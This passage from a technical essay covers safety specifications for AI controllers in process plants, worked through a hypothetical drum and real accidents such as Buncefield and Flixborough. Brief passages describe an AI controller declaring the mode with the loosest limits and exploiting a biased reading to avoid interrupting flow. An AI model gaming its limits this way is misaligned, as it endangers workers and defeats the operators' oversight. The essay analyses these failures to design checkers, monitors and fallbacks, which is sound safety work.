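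Rawlings and colleagues check automation programs for this kind of fault. If each mode's variable is 1 when the mode is active and 0 otherwise, the requirement for V-1 is

G (empty + filling + running + draining = 1)

This rules out gaps and overlaps. They also test whether every mode stays reachable, which exposes the flaw in their invented example of a reactor that could never reset. The program alone can be enough to prove that there are no gaps or overlaps, but it can only reveal failures of reachability, because a route to "running" that exists in the logic may need a level that the real drum never reaches.

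Gaps also occur in written procedures. ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a standby mode called Safe Park for its fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The CSB investigated an explosion there in February 2015. ExxonMobil had no operating procedure for Safe Park (CSB, 2021), and the unit was running without predetermined safe operating limits or shutdown criteria. The CSB recommended that the company write procedures for every mode and specify what each safety-critical device must do in each one.

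Even a complete set of modes gives little protection if the controller is wrong about which mode the plant is in. At Texas City, the day operator thought the night shift had filled only the tower, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. An AI controller that can declare the mode itself may also learn to choose the mode with the loosest limits. For example, it could avoid V-1's 1.0 m minimum by declaring that the drum was filling.

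The mode should therefore depend on measurements and an operator's authorisation. If the measurements fit two modes, the controller should stay within the limits of both. Suppose the pump's status signal fails when the level reads 1.5 m, so V-1 could be filling or running. The controller would satisfy both modes' limits on the liquid by keeping the inflow at or below 30 m³/h and the level above 1.0 m.

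### Studying and checking the procedure

A HAZOP study of a procedure examines its steps instead of sections of the plant. In Ostrowski and Keim's method, the team divides the procedure into short sequences and asks, for each one, whether a mistake could have serious consequences. If so, the team goes through that sequence step by step, using 20 guide words as prompts.

"When" asks whether the order or timing matters, and "how long" whether the duration does. The answers translate well into temporal logic. For V-1's startup,

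¬pump on U (M ≥ 1.1)

means that the pump stays off until the reading reaches 1.1 m. "Who" asks whether the step needs a certain number of people, which a formula about levels and valves can't express.

ExxonMobil analysed 27 of these studies in 2008 and counted about 1,200 findings, or 44 per study. Ostrowski and Keim don't say how many involved serious hazards, so the total mainly shows that the procedures needed many corrections.

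Batch plants need this kind of study even in normal production, because each batch goes through several stages. *An automated system for batch hazard and operability studies* (Palmer and Chung, 2009) describes CHECKOP, a program that produces a HAZOP report from a description of the plant and its operating instructions. The program tracks the plant's state, so it can analyze the effects of operators' actions as well as deviations in variables such as temperature.

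The International Society of Automation's ISA-106 reports describe how to automate procedures such as startup in continuous plants. Each step includes a command, an action, and a check that the action worked. For V-1, the check after "start the pump" would detect the failure that creates the gap between filling and running.

A model checker can then look for the effects of mistakes in carrying out the procedure. V-1's startup has three steps: open the inlet to half flow, wait for a reading of 1.1 m, and start the pump. If the model lets an operator skip or swap steps, the checker finds that skipping the last step leads to a trip and that swapping steps can make the pump run dry. An engineer could find both problems by hand, but not every combination of mistakes in a long procedure. The model should also let one crew stop partway and another resume, as happened at Texas City.

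### When shutting down is dangerous

An action checker needs a fallback for when it rejects every action the AI controller proposes. Shutdown works as the fallback for V-1 if the upstream vessel can hold the liquid, but for other equipment it can be one of the most dangerous operations.

In April 2018, workers were shutting down the FCC unit at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, for maintenance. An FCC unit contains air and flammable hydrocarbons in connected vessels. Air flowed into the hydrocarbon side, and two vessels exploded. Debris punctured a storage tank, and hot asphalt spread through the refinery and caught fire. The accident injured 36 people and caused about $550 million in damage, according to the CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022).

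The operators had closed the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, as the shutdown procedure required, so a fallback that simply closes valves might not have prevented the explosion. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) calls for a barrier of steam or inert gas between the air and the hydrocarbons, and for documentation of what happens if the plant leaves its "transient operation safe operating limits". An incident summary from IChemE gives one such limit, which can be written as

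(reactor pressure > regenerator pressure ∧ reactor pressure > fractionator pressure) U (isolation blind in place)

The fractionator is the column that separates the products, and the blind is a plate that blocks its inlet. The controller has to maintain these pressure differences throughout the shutdown, so it can't stop everything at once.

Equipment can become dangerous after a shutdown too. At First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, a distillation column exploded in 2002, five weeks after the company shut it down. The column still contained 1,200 gallons (about 4,500 litres) of mononitrotoluene, and leaking steam valves heated the chemical until it decomposed. A specification would have needed a temperature limit in the column's "off" mode for as long as any mononitrotoluene remained.

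An emergency shutdown may also leave the plant in a different state than a planned shutdown would. *Understanding and Managing Risk During Transient Operations* distinguishes ten startup and shutdown modes and asks whether a plant needs a different startup procedure after an emergency. If the controller assumes that every shutdown leaves V-1 empty, it may begin filling a drum that already holds 4 m of liquid.

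Each shutdown also leads to another startup. If Amoco's factor of ten applies per hour, a one-day startup carries as much risk as ten days of normal running. A controller that shuts the plant down whenever it is uncertain could therefore make accidents more likely. For a small problem, it may be safer to reduce V-1's inflow and wait for an operator, provided this holding mode has its own limits and a maximum duration.

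## What if the plant is not in the state its documents describe?

The proofs about V-1 assume that the trip works and that the level reading is accurate to within 0.1 m. If a technician has switched off the trip or the level instrument has stuck, the proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to the real drum. Two accidents show how such assumptions can fail without anyone noticing.

### Buncefield

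The petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot in 2005 had a gauge that showed the level in the control room and could set off three alarms. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was meant to shut off the incoming petrol. According to *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank kept filling, so the reading never reached an alarm level. The switch didn't work either. The tank overflowed by 5:37 a.m. and the vapour exploded shortly after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people.

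A formal specification for the tank would have assumed that

G (|M − L| ≤ e)

G (L ≥ switch level → incoming valves close)

where e is the gauge's normal error. Both assumptions were false.

There was plenty of evidence that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the maintenance contractor. Nobody found the cause. The supervisors didn't log every fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

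The switch gave no such warning. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped below horizontal, it disabled the switch. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. A test could therefore leave the switch disabled while the maintenance record showed that it had recently been tested.

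A controller would have had trouble stopping the flow even if it had detected the problem. The red emergency stop button on the control screen had never worked, and several supervisors didn't know this. The supervisors also couldn't see the flow rate in the pipeline filling the tank, which rose from 550 to 900 m³/h shortly before the explosion. At the higher rate, a controller would have needed 64% more free space in the tank to stop the flow in time.

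### The Bayer plant at Institute

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The vessel was used to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by decomposing it in solvent at about 135 °C. The decomposition gives off heat, which the vessel's cooler could remove fast enough only if the average methomyl concentration stayed below about 0.5%. Interlocks were supposed to keep the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

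The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) reports that operators bypassed the temperature interlock during startup and that programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Operators then fed methomyl waste into a nearly empty vessel without first filling it with hot solvent. Investigators estimated that the contents were at least 40% methomyl just before the reaction ran away.

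Bayer's 2005 HAZOP study had assumed that the interlocks stayed active in every operating mode. A translator would have copied this as

G (solvent too cold → feed valve closed)

Some operators regularly bypassed the temperature interlock at startup. They told investigators that the heater could only bring the solvent to about 130 °C, so they opened the feed a few degrees early and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked when the vessel already held hot solvent. If the world model had included the heater's real limit, a verifier could have shown that the feed valve would never open with the interlock active, and engineers could then have expected someone to bypass it.

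The instruments were misleading too. The temperature rose much as the operator expected, and a meter showed steam flowing to the heater. But the steam valve was closed, and the heat was coming from the decomposing chemicals. A check that compared the steam flow with the temperature might well have passed, because both readings were consistent with heating by steam.

### How often is protection missing?

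Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes the results of tests on safety equipment at oil and gas facilities. These are some of its figures for 2025:

| Equipment | Average share of tests failed | Industry norm | Facilities above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Shutdown valves on risers (pipes between seabed and platform) | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
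| Blowdown valves, which release pressure | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Relief valves | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |

V-1's trip is assumed to fail 0.02 times a year, so it would fail about 2% of its yearly tests, which looks realistic for an average facility. But a controller runs at one particular facility, which may be much worse than average. The figures also exclude working equipment that someone has bypassed, and they may not apply to onshore chemical plants.

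Overdue maintenance is also common. The backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The backlog for safety-critical equipment fell somewhat, but several facilities were still behind their own schedules for maintaining it. In Havtil's 2025 survey, more than 40% of workers said inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Britain's trend may be better, since OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports that offshore maintenance backlogs continued to fall in 2024.

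A more basic obstacle for a controller is that some companies don't know which of their protections are weak, as Havtil's director of supervision said in Offshore's *Inquest identifies failings over wave ingress at Åsgard A FPSO*. Offshore also reported that an audit of the control room for Norway's Valemon field found out-of-date technical documents and deficiencies in how staff monitored safety functions.

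### Turning assumptions into variables

Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that an autonomous vehicle has to keep checking whether the conditions it was validated under still hold, and work out what follows if they don't. V-1's controller could do the same with three variables: whether the trip is bypassed (Y), how long ago technicians last tested it, and whether the level reading is healthy (H).

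Y should come directly from the safety instrumented system, and the AI controller must not be able to change it. Bayer's control system required a password to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors often left their passwords logged in. Software cannot detect some bypasses. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes a form, used at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas, for recording whether a bypass is in the software or is a wire across two terminals. The controller has information about a wire only if someone enters it.

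An overdue test is weaker evidence of a problem than a bypass. The chance that V-1's trip has failed unnoticed is 2% when the yearly test falls due and 3% if the test is six months late. The owner therefore has little reason to react as if the trip were certainly out of action, and might instead have the controller hold the level lower until the test, so that fewer disturbances raise it to the trip point.

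After a fault, it would be safer to keep the health signal H false until someone has found and recorded the cause. At Buncefield, a signal that returned to normal whenever the gauge started moving again would have cleared itself after each of the earlier faults.

### V-1 with its trip bypassed

V-1's 3.3 m limit keeps the level at or below 4.0 m only while the controller works. If the controller crashes with the inlet open, the trip has to stop the flow, or a person does if the trip is bypassed.

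Suppose a separate alarm sounds when the controller misses its turn, which may be five minutes after its last action. The operator then needs up to 20 minutes to reach the inlet valve, which takes another minute to close. At full flow the level rises 2.6 m in those 26 minutes, so the highest safe reading is

4.5 − 0.1 − 2.6 = 1.8 m

This would rule out nearly half the normal range. At half flow the level rises only 1.3 m, and the limit is 3.1 m. The specification could therefore require

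G (Y → inflow ≤ 30 m³/h)

G (Y ∧ controller's turn ∧ M > 3.1 → command inlet valve to close)

The controller can't be the only thing limiting the inflow, because it might fail by opening the inlet fully. An operator could partly close an upstream hand valve that the controller can't move.

Deshpande lists other substitutes for a bypassed overfill trip, such as comparing the size of a delivery with the free space in the tank. If V-1's reading is 2.0 m, the true level is at most 2.1 m, which leaves room for 24 m³. If the upstream vessel contains no more than that and nothing refills it, V-1 can't pass its limit even if the controller fails and nobody responds.

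A bypass also needs a time limit. At Port Arthur, staff need further authorisation to continue a bypass beyond 60 hours. If the substitute measures achieved nothing, 60 hours without the trip would use 68% of V-1's yearly overfill budget. The specification should count the total bypassed hours in a year, because otherwise staff could end each bypass after 59 hours and start another.

For planned work, the drum should reach its tighter limits before anyone disables the trip:

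¬Y U (inflow ≤ 30 m³/h ∧ M ≤ 3.1)

The controller can't prepare in this way for a sudden instrument fault. If the level reading becomes unhealthy while the trip is bypassed, the controller should close the inlet, provided the upstream vessel can hold the liquid. It can't rely on the alarm, which may use the same faulty reading.

### Detecting a bad reading

If two instruments measure the level in the same tank and each is accurate to within 0.1 m, their readings can't differ by more than 0.2 m. If they do, at least one instrument is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Until someone finds out, the controller should use the higher reading to prevent an overfill and the lower one to protect the pump. Comparing both with a third instrument usually reveals the faulty one, unless two share the same fault.

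The flows provide another check on the gauge, as they would have at Texas City. At Buncefield, filling continued at 550 m³/h after the gauge stuck, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). Half an hour later, and still two hours before the overflow, the tank had gained 275 m³, nearly 5% of its capacity, but the reading had not changed.

Sources differ on whether the gauging system could have raised an alarm. The Competent Authority says later versions could compare the level with filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes an installed function that compared intended and actual movements of liquid, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank.

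Flow meters have errors too. Suppose those on V-1's inlet and outlet can each be wrong by 3 m³/h. Together they can misstate the change in level by 0.01 m per minute. Now suppose the reading sticks at 2.0 m just as the outlet shuts, with the inlet at half flow:

| Time | Level according to the flows | Level according to the stuck reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.9 to 2.1 m | 1.9 to 2.1 m |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 to 2.4 m | 1.9 to 2.1 m |
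| 10 minutes | 2.3 to 2.7 m | 1.9 to 2.1 m |

After five minutes the two ranges no longer overlap, so one of the assumptions must be false. But if the drum gains only 6 m³/h, the flow meters' errors could account for the whole difference. The ranges would keep overlapping while the level rose from 2.0 to 4.5 m in just over four hours.

A state estimator is software that combines such measurements into one estimate of the plant's condition. A version with error bounds tracks the range of levels that fits all the evidence. The specification can then apply to the top of that range, U:

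G (controller's turn ∧ U > 3.4 → command inlet valve to close)

With a healthy reading, U is at most M + 0.1, so this rule is never stricter than the 3.3 m limit. If the estimator detects a fault and discards the reading, it has to rely on the flows alone, and its range widens by 0.01 m per minute in each direction. Starting from U = 2.1 m with equal measured flows, the controller would have to close the inlet after 130 minutes. The same rule therefore restricts the controller more as its information gets older, without a separate rule for each case.

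### Optimising on a biased reading

These checks can all pass when a reading is wrong by a constant amount. Suppose V-1's instrument reads 0.7 m low, the trip is bypassed, and staff have forgotten to tell the controller about the bypass. The outlet then shuts while the inlet is fully open. The controller loses reward whenever it interrupts the flow, so it waits as long as its 3.3 m rule allows.

| Moment | Reading | True level |
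|---|---|---|
| Controller's turn, no action required | 3.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Next turn, controller closes the inlet | 3.8 m | 4.5 m |
| Valve closed | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |

The drum has passed its safe operating limit, but the highest recorded reading is 3.9 m, so the action checker detects no violation. The readings rise exactly as calculated from the flows, because a constant error cancels out when software compares changes in level. An estimator that took its starting level from this instrument would have the same error. A cautious operator who closed the inlet when the alarm sounded at 3.0 m would have stopped the true level at 3.8 m, even without knowing about the fault.

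An optimiser may also inadvertently select for faulty instruments. Suppose ten drums all contain 2.0 m of liquid, and the controller sends each delivery to the drum that appears to have the most room. It will choose the drum with the lowest level reading. That reading will tend to be too low, even if the errors average zero across the ten drums.

To find a constant error, the controller needs a reference that doesn't depend on the instrument. V-1's owner could fix a float switch at 2.0 m, inside the normal range. When the liquid passes it, the reading should be between 1.9 and 2.1 m, but the faulty instrument would show 1.3 m. A controller that always keeps the drum nearly full would never perform this check, so the specification should require it:

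G (F≤30d (float switch changes state))

If the float itself sticks, the controller can't satisfy this requirement, and staff will learn of the fault within 30 days.

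## How does a specification keep up with a modified plant?

Companies replace pumps, change alarm settings and reroute pipes for as long as a plant runs. Any of these modifications can make a constraint wrong, even if nobody edits it. Management of change, the required review and recording of modifications, is meant to prevent this. Engineers often trace the practice to an explosion in 1974.

### Flixborough

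On 1 June 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, exploded at the Nypro works near Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), attributes the explosion to a modification that the company had made two months earlier.

The plant passed hot cyclohexane through six reactors in a row. In March, staff found a crack about six feet (1.8 m) long in the fifth reactor. Workers had earlier improvised by spraying small leaks with cooling water, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel and caused the crack. Managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe.

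The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and it had flexible bellows at each end. The engineers calculated that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe could withstand the pressure, but nobody calculated the effect of the bends. At working pressure, a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe, and the bellows took sideways forces that their maker had not designed them for. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and nobody still on site had both the training to recognise the problem and the authority to insist on a solution. The plant was running again four days after the decision.

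A translator working from the plant's documents might have written

G (pressure ≤ 11)

because the safety valve opened at 11 kg/cm², or about 11 times atmospheric pressure. This was a sound limit for the original reactors. The new pipe could burst well below it, so a controller could have obeyed the formula right up to the explosion. Staff had tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm². The inquiry concluded that a proper strength test, at more than 11, would almost certainly have broken it.

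The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. Mundy notes in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (2024) that few people appreciated the idea of management of change at the time.

### What counts as a change?

The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals, as published in the eCFR, requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as an identical pump but not a larger one.

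Small changes also need review. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), which draws on a programme of refinery inspections, describes refineries that changed an alarm setting or installed a bypass around a control valve without a review. The trip's proof assumes that all flow into V-1 passes through its inlet valve, and a bypass around that valve would make this assumption false.

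A plant can change without new equipment. After a fatal gas release in West Virginia, workers told investigators they no longer had to wear respirators once the plant moved from production to decommissioning, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*.

Before making a change, the employer must determine its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers need training before the restart. The employer must update the operating procedures and the recorded process information, including P&IDs and safe limits, wherever the change affects them. If the process information changes, a pre-startup review must confirm that the construction matches the design.

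The rule leaves the choice of reviewers largely to the employer. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes* reports that sometimes only one or two people do the pre-startup review, and recommends a team from operations, engineering, maintenance and safety.

The rule doesn't explicitly require the employer to update the hazard study after each change. It does require a team to revalidate the study at least every five years, so a HAZOP row can be almost five years behind the plant. Revalidation may still miss changes. Chemical Processing reports that teams often have no documented list of the changes since the last study, or fail to carry those changes into the worksheets.

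### How often are the documents wrong?

OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) reports that inspectors issued 348 process safety citations at 14 refineries in the first year of the refinery programme, about 25 each. Primatech's *Refinery and Pilot Chemical NEP Citations* (2013) counts 37 refinery citations for missing or incorrect P&IDs and 92 for management of change. In 39 of the 92, the company had not established a procedure or had not followed it.

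These figures don't show what share of drawings is wrong, because one citation may cover a single drawing or a whole refinery. But OSHA says many refineries failed to keep their P&IDs accurate and that the problems were frequently systemic. A 2012 column in Chemical Processing attributes the problem to missing budgets and to nobody being responsible for the drawings. The columnist spent an afternoon searching for case histories and found none.

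Some of the errors would be serious in a specification. *Attachment B Citation Summaries* describes a safety valve whose inlet was chained shut, although the P&ID showed it sealed open. A world model built from that drawing would include pressure relief that the plant didn't have.

Limits have similar problems. According to Chemical Processing, plants that keep operating limits and safe limits in separate tables risk discrepancies as equipment changes. It also reports that auditors often find material balances that were not updated after throughput increased. At one refinery, a hazard team recommended evaluating how higher throughput would affect a crude oil unit and its relief system, but OSHA found the recommendation unresolved.

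### Linking each constraint to its reasons

A formal specification can make such gaps easier to find if each constraint comes with a list of everything it depends on. For V-1's rule that the controller must close the inlet above a reading of 3.3 m, the list would be:

| Premise | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which the trip acts | 4.0 m | Cause-and-effect matrix |
| Reading error | 0.1 m | Instrument data sheet |
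| Cross-section of the drum | 10 m² | Vessel drawing |
| Maximum inflow | 60 m³/h | Inlet valve size and feed pump pressure |
| Control interval | 5 minutes | Controller settings |
| Valve closing time | 1 minute | Safety requirements specification |

The constraint also needs links to the HAZOP row that explains why it exists and to the calculation that produced 3.3 m. If anyone changes a linked item, software marks the constraint as unproved until someone rechecks it.

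An unproved constraint should stay in force, because removing it would give the controller more freedom while the safe limits are uncertain. But the modification may have made the constraint too loose, so the owner should either finish the check before starting the modified equipment or hold the changed quantity at its old value until the check is done.

The list is only useful if it is complete. The translator of V-1's HAZOP row took the maximum inflow from the size of the inlet valve, but a valve passes more liquid when the pressure behind it rises. If the list named only the valve, a new pump could raise the inflow without anything being marked as unproved.

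### A larger pump for V-1

Suppose the owner installs a larger feed pump that raises the maximum inflow to 90 m³/h. The level can now rise 0.15 m per minute. Over the controller's five-minute interval and the minute that the valve takes to close, that is 0.9 m, so the highest safe reading becomes

4.0 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 3.0 m

This is the alarm point. Nobody has changed the drum, its level instruments, the alarm or the trip, and the pump may be on a different drawing. A team that reviewed only the drum could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

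If the limit stayed at 3.3 m, the true level could reach 4.3 m before the controller closed the inlet. The trip would normally act first, so the drum wouldn't overfill. But the controller would now cause trips it used to prevent, and the LOPA allows it to place only one demand on the trip in ten years.

With the links in place, the new inflow also marks other parts of the specification as unproved:

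| Item | Old pump | New pump | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level after a trip | 4.2 m | 4.25 m | Still safe |
| Operator's shortest time between alarm and trip | 8 minutes | 5 minutes 20 seconds | LOPA may give the alarm too much credit |
| Controller's highest safe reading | 3.3 m | 3.0 m | Limit must fall |
| Inflow through the partly closed hand valve | 30 m³/h | about 45 m³/h | Drum could overfill |

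The last row concerns the hand valve that limits the inflow while the trip is bypassed. If its position stays the same, the higher pressure pushes about 50% more liquid through it. The bypass plan allows 26 minutes for a person to stop the flow after a controller failure, starting from a true level of up to 3.2 m. At 45 m³/h, the level would rise 1.95 m in that time and reach 5.15 m, which is 0.65 m above the safe operating limit of 4.5 m. A reviewer considering the pump would probably not think to check a valve position in a maintenance plan.

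The new 3.0 m limit is awkward because the alarm will often alert an operator just before the controller corrects the rise on its own. The owner could restore the 3.3 m limit by having the controller act every three minutes instead of every five.

The earlier joint limit, M ≤ 3.9 − 0.6 × (inflow / 60), needs no new number because it already includes the flow. At 90 m³/h it gives 3.0 m. The flow meter's range still needs checking, because if the meter can't read above 60 m³/h, the formula will go on allowing 3.3 m at the higher flow.

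### Version control and proof certificates

ARIA wants the tools from its Safeguarded AI programme to provide version control for world models and specifications, recording every change as an incremental update, or "patch". The tools would also use proof certificates, which are written arguments that software can check quickly.

After the pump change, the software would recheck the certificate for the 3.3 m limit using the new inflow. One step adds the reading, the error and the rise, and the total must not exceed 4.0 m. The new inflow increases the total from 3.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 4.0 m to 4.3 m, so the check fails at a line that an engineer can read. ARIA describes these tools as aims, and a company would still have to connect them to its own engineering records.

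### Checking a modified program

Regression verification checks whether a new version of a control program still does what the old one did. This could help with changes made after commissioning, which caused a fifth of the control-system failures that HSE studied. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar, 2025) describes a method for programs written as sequential function charts, which are diagrams of steps and the conditions for moving between them.

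Their tool divides both programs into short paths. For each path in the old program, it searches the new one for a path, or a combination of paths, that runs under the same conditions, changes the variables in the same way and ends at the same clock tick. If every old path has a match, the new program contains the old one.

Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar tested the tool on upgrades of 80 programs from an open library, and it confirmed nearly 90% of the upgrades. It sometimes rejects a correct one. When they split a program's loop in two without changing the result, the tool couldn't match the versions. The average check took 1.4 seconds for programs of about 20 lines and 6.1 seconds for those of about 90, roughly a quarter of the time an existing tool needed.

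Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar write that a "yes" from the tool eliminates the need for further testing. That claim is too strong for safety logic because the tool ignores variables that appear in only one version of the program. In their example, the upgrade adds a guard sensor that can stop a robot arm, and the tool still reports that the new program contains the old one. If an upgrade to V-1's program added a maintenance signal that blocked the trip, the tool might ignore the signal and accept the upgrade.

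Engineers should therefore also check the new program directly against the trip's formula. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes a model checker for controller programs that CERN has offered free since 2020. A company could run such a check after every edit. Neither kind of check would detect V-1's new pump, because installing the pump doesn't change the program.

### Comparing the documents with each other and with the plant

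Software can also check documents against the running logic. For V-1, every night it could compare the trip point in the logic solver with the matrix, and the alarm setting with the table of limits.

Chemical Processing recommends similar comparisons for human auditors. If a HAZOP worksheet says that a high level leads to a release, the table of limits should include a limit for that level. If the table gives a safe pressure limit of 100 psi but the relief valve opens at 150 psi, someone should find out why. These checks are simple enough to automate where the plant's data uses common tags and formats.

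Such a comparison would miss the chained valve unless the valve reported its position. CEP recommends that hazard teams visit the process area during a study and report any P&ID that doesn't match it.

### A new AI model is also a change

*5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) advises companies to treat deploying AI as a change, assessing hazards and consulting the affected workers before and after launch. The same reasoning applies when a company retrains or replaces the model.

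The design specification needs the separate limit on demands as well as the requirement that the controller keep V-1 within its limits. Otherwise, a company could argue that any retrained model that keeps V-1 within its limits is a replacement in kind, even if it keeps the drum fuller than the old model did and so could cause more alarms and trips.

Retraining doesn't affect every proof. The proof that the 3.3 m rule is safe holds for any model if an action checker enforces the rule. A proof about the neural network becomes void as soon as the network's weights change, and so does any evidence about the demand rate. It would take about 30 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that a model causes at most one demand every ten years, so a company that retrains every month can never collect this evidence from the plant. It would have to rely on simulations, and perhaps on a trial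 in which the new model proposes actions while the old one stays in control.

A model that keeps learning during operation changes too often for anyone to review each version. The owner can switch off learning in the plant or limit updates to parts of the model that the proofs don't depend on. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should prohibit updates without notice.

Changes to the plant can also make the model unsuitable. A network trained on inflows of up to 60 m³/h has not been trained on 90 m³/h, so the model needs to be reviewed for V-1's new pump even if the weights stay the same.

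### When the checks get in the way

If correcting a spelling on a P&ID marked every linked constraint as unproved, engineers would soon approve the rechecks without reading them. This already happens with paper-based reviews. Chemical Processing reports that the assessment of a change's safety impact is often just a ticked box, and that some checklists are too long to be useful.

Links to individual values, such as the maximum inflow, cause fewer false warnings than links to whole documents. Software can also redo the routine proofs by itself. If a plant makes 300 changes a year and each one affects 20 constraints, there are 6,000 rechecks. If software can complete 98% of them, engineers have to check only 120.

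Another option is to prove constraints with room for future changes. If V-1's owner had assumed a maximum inflow of 100 m³/h from the start, the new pump would not have invalidated the stricter 2.9 m limit that preceded the 3.0 m one. The drum would have had 0.4 m less usable height while the old pump was running.

The hardest cases are urgent repairs. The managers at Flixborough wanted to resume production quickly, and if approving a pipe had taken three weeks, they would have been tempted to bypass the approval system, as Bayer's operators bypassed the interlock that kept them from starting up. For V-1, a quick approval could let the new pump run immediately while engineers finish the proofs for 90 m³/h, provided that something the controller can't override caps the inflow at 60 m³/h. Such an arrangement needs an end date. According to Chemical Processing, good practice generally limits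 temporary changes to six months and two or three extensions, but companies seldom limit the number of extensions.

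## Should an AI controller move setpoints or valves?

In V-1, an operator chooses the target level, or setpoint, and an ordinary control loop moves the inlet valve to hold the level there. An AI controller could take over either job. If it chooses the setpoint, the loop still reacts to a stopped pump within seconds, but if it moves the valve, nothing else reacts until the level reaches the alarm or the trip.

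### Four grades of authority

| Authority | Example for V-1 | What someone must verify | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest a target level of 1.8 m | The operator has the information and time to reject it | However long the operator can safely wait |
| Setpoints within bounds | Set the target level to 1.8 m | The drum stays safe at every permitted setpoint and on the way between them | Usually minutes |
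| Pre-approved procedures | Start a written procedure that halves the inflow | The procedure in advance, and its starting conditions at the time | Seconds to minutes |
| Valve movements | Open the inlet valve to 80% | Each movement, against every disturbance that could occur before the next one | Less than the process needs to reach a limit |

Suppose V-1's outlet shuts when the level is 2.5 m and the inlet is fully open. A loop that starts closing the inlet valve within a second stops the level at about 2.6 m. An AI that moves the valve itself every five minutes, and has just done so, lets the level rise to 3.1 m, above the alarm point. A crash also matters less if the AI only moves setpoints, because the loop keeps holding the last setpoint, whereas without a loop the valve stays wherever the AI left it.

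Authority also depends on who approves an action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models propose at plants, distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory system can only explain and recommend, a supervised one proposes actions for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous one acts within a fixed list of commands and limits. The system's authority may shrink during an upset, for example if a sensor becomes unreliable, but a claim of need in the model's output isn't enough to expand it.

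### Enforcing the limits while the plant runs

An action checker accepts or rejects each action the AI proposes. Suppose V-1's reading is 3.45 m and the AI proposes to leave the inlet fully open for another five minutes. The earlier joint limit, M ≤ 3.9 − 0.6 × (inflow / 60), allows full flow only up to 3.3 m, so the checker rejects the proposal. The plant still needs an action, and repeating the last accepted one would be a poor choice here because that action was to leave the valve open.

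A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. For V-1, it chooses the inflow u that solves

minimise |u − u_AI| subject to M ≤ 3.9 − 0.6 × (u / 60)

where u_AI is the inflow that the AI proposed. At a reading of 3.45 m, the filter reduces 60 m³/h to 45 m³/h. This interrupts production less than a rejection would, but it can also hide a bad controller, because the plant keeps running smoothly while the filter corrects every move. The owner should therefore count the corrections.

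The Simplex design uses two controllers, an advanced one and a simple fallback that engineers have verified. The advanced controller runs the plant as long as a trusted monitor can ensure the plant stays safe. Otherwise, the monitor switches control to the fallback, so the advanced controller itself does not need to be proven safe. Misra and colleagues also mention a version called Black-Box Simplex, which uses checks during operation to keep a system safe when nobody can inspect the controller's inner workings.

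The monitor can run much more often than the AI does. If V-1's monitor checks the level every second and its fallback closes the inlet, the highest safe reading is

4.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 3.8 m

which allows for the reading error and the minute that the valve takes to close. The limit was 3.3 m when only the AI could act, once every five minutes. The design also needs a rule for handing control back, such as a reading below 2.5 m, or the two controllers could alternate every few seconds.

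All three methods depend on the world model, and all three need at least one safe action to be available.

### Reasoning models on a simulated plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant. The simulated plant has a reactor, a separator and a stripper (a column that purifies the product). It shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high or the level in a vessel leaves its allowed range. The models had no special training and were given only the information an operator would have, plus a simulator for testing ideas.

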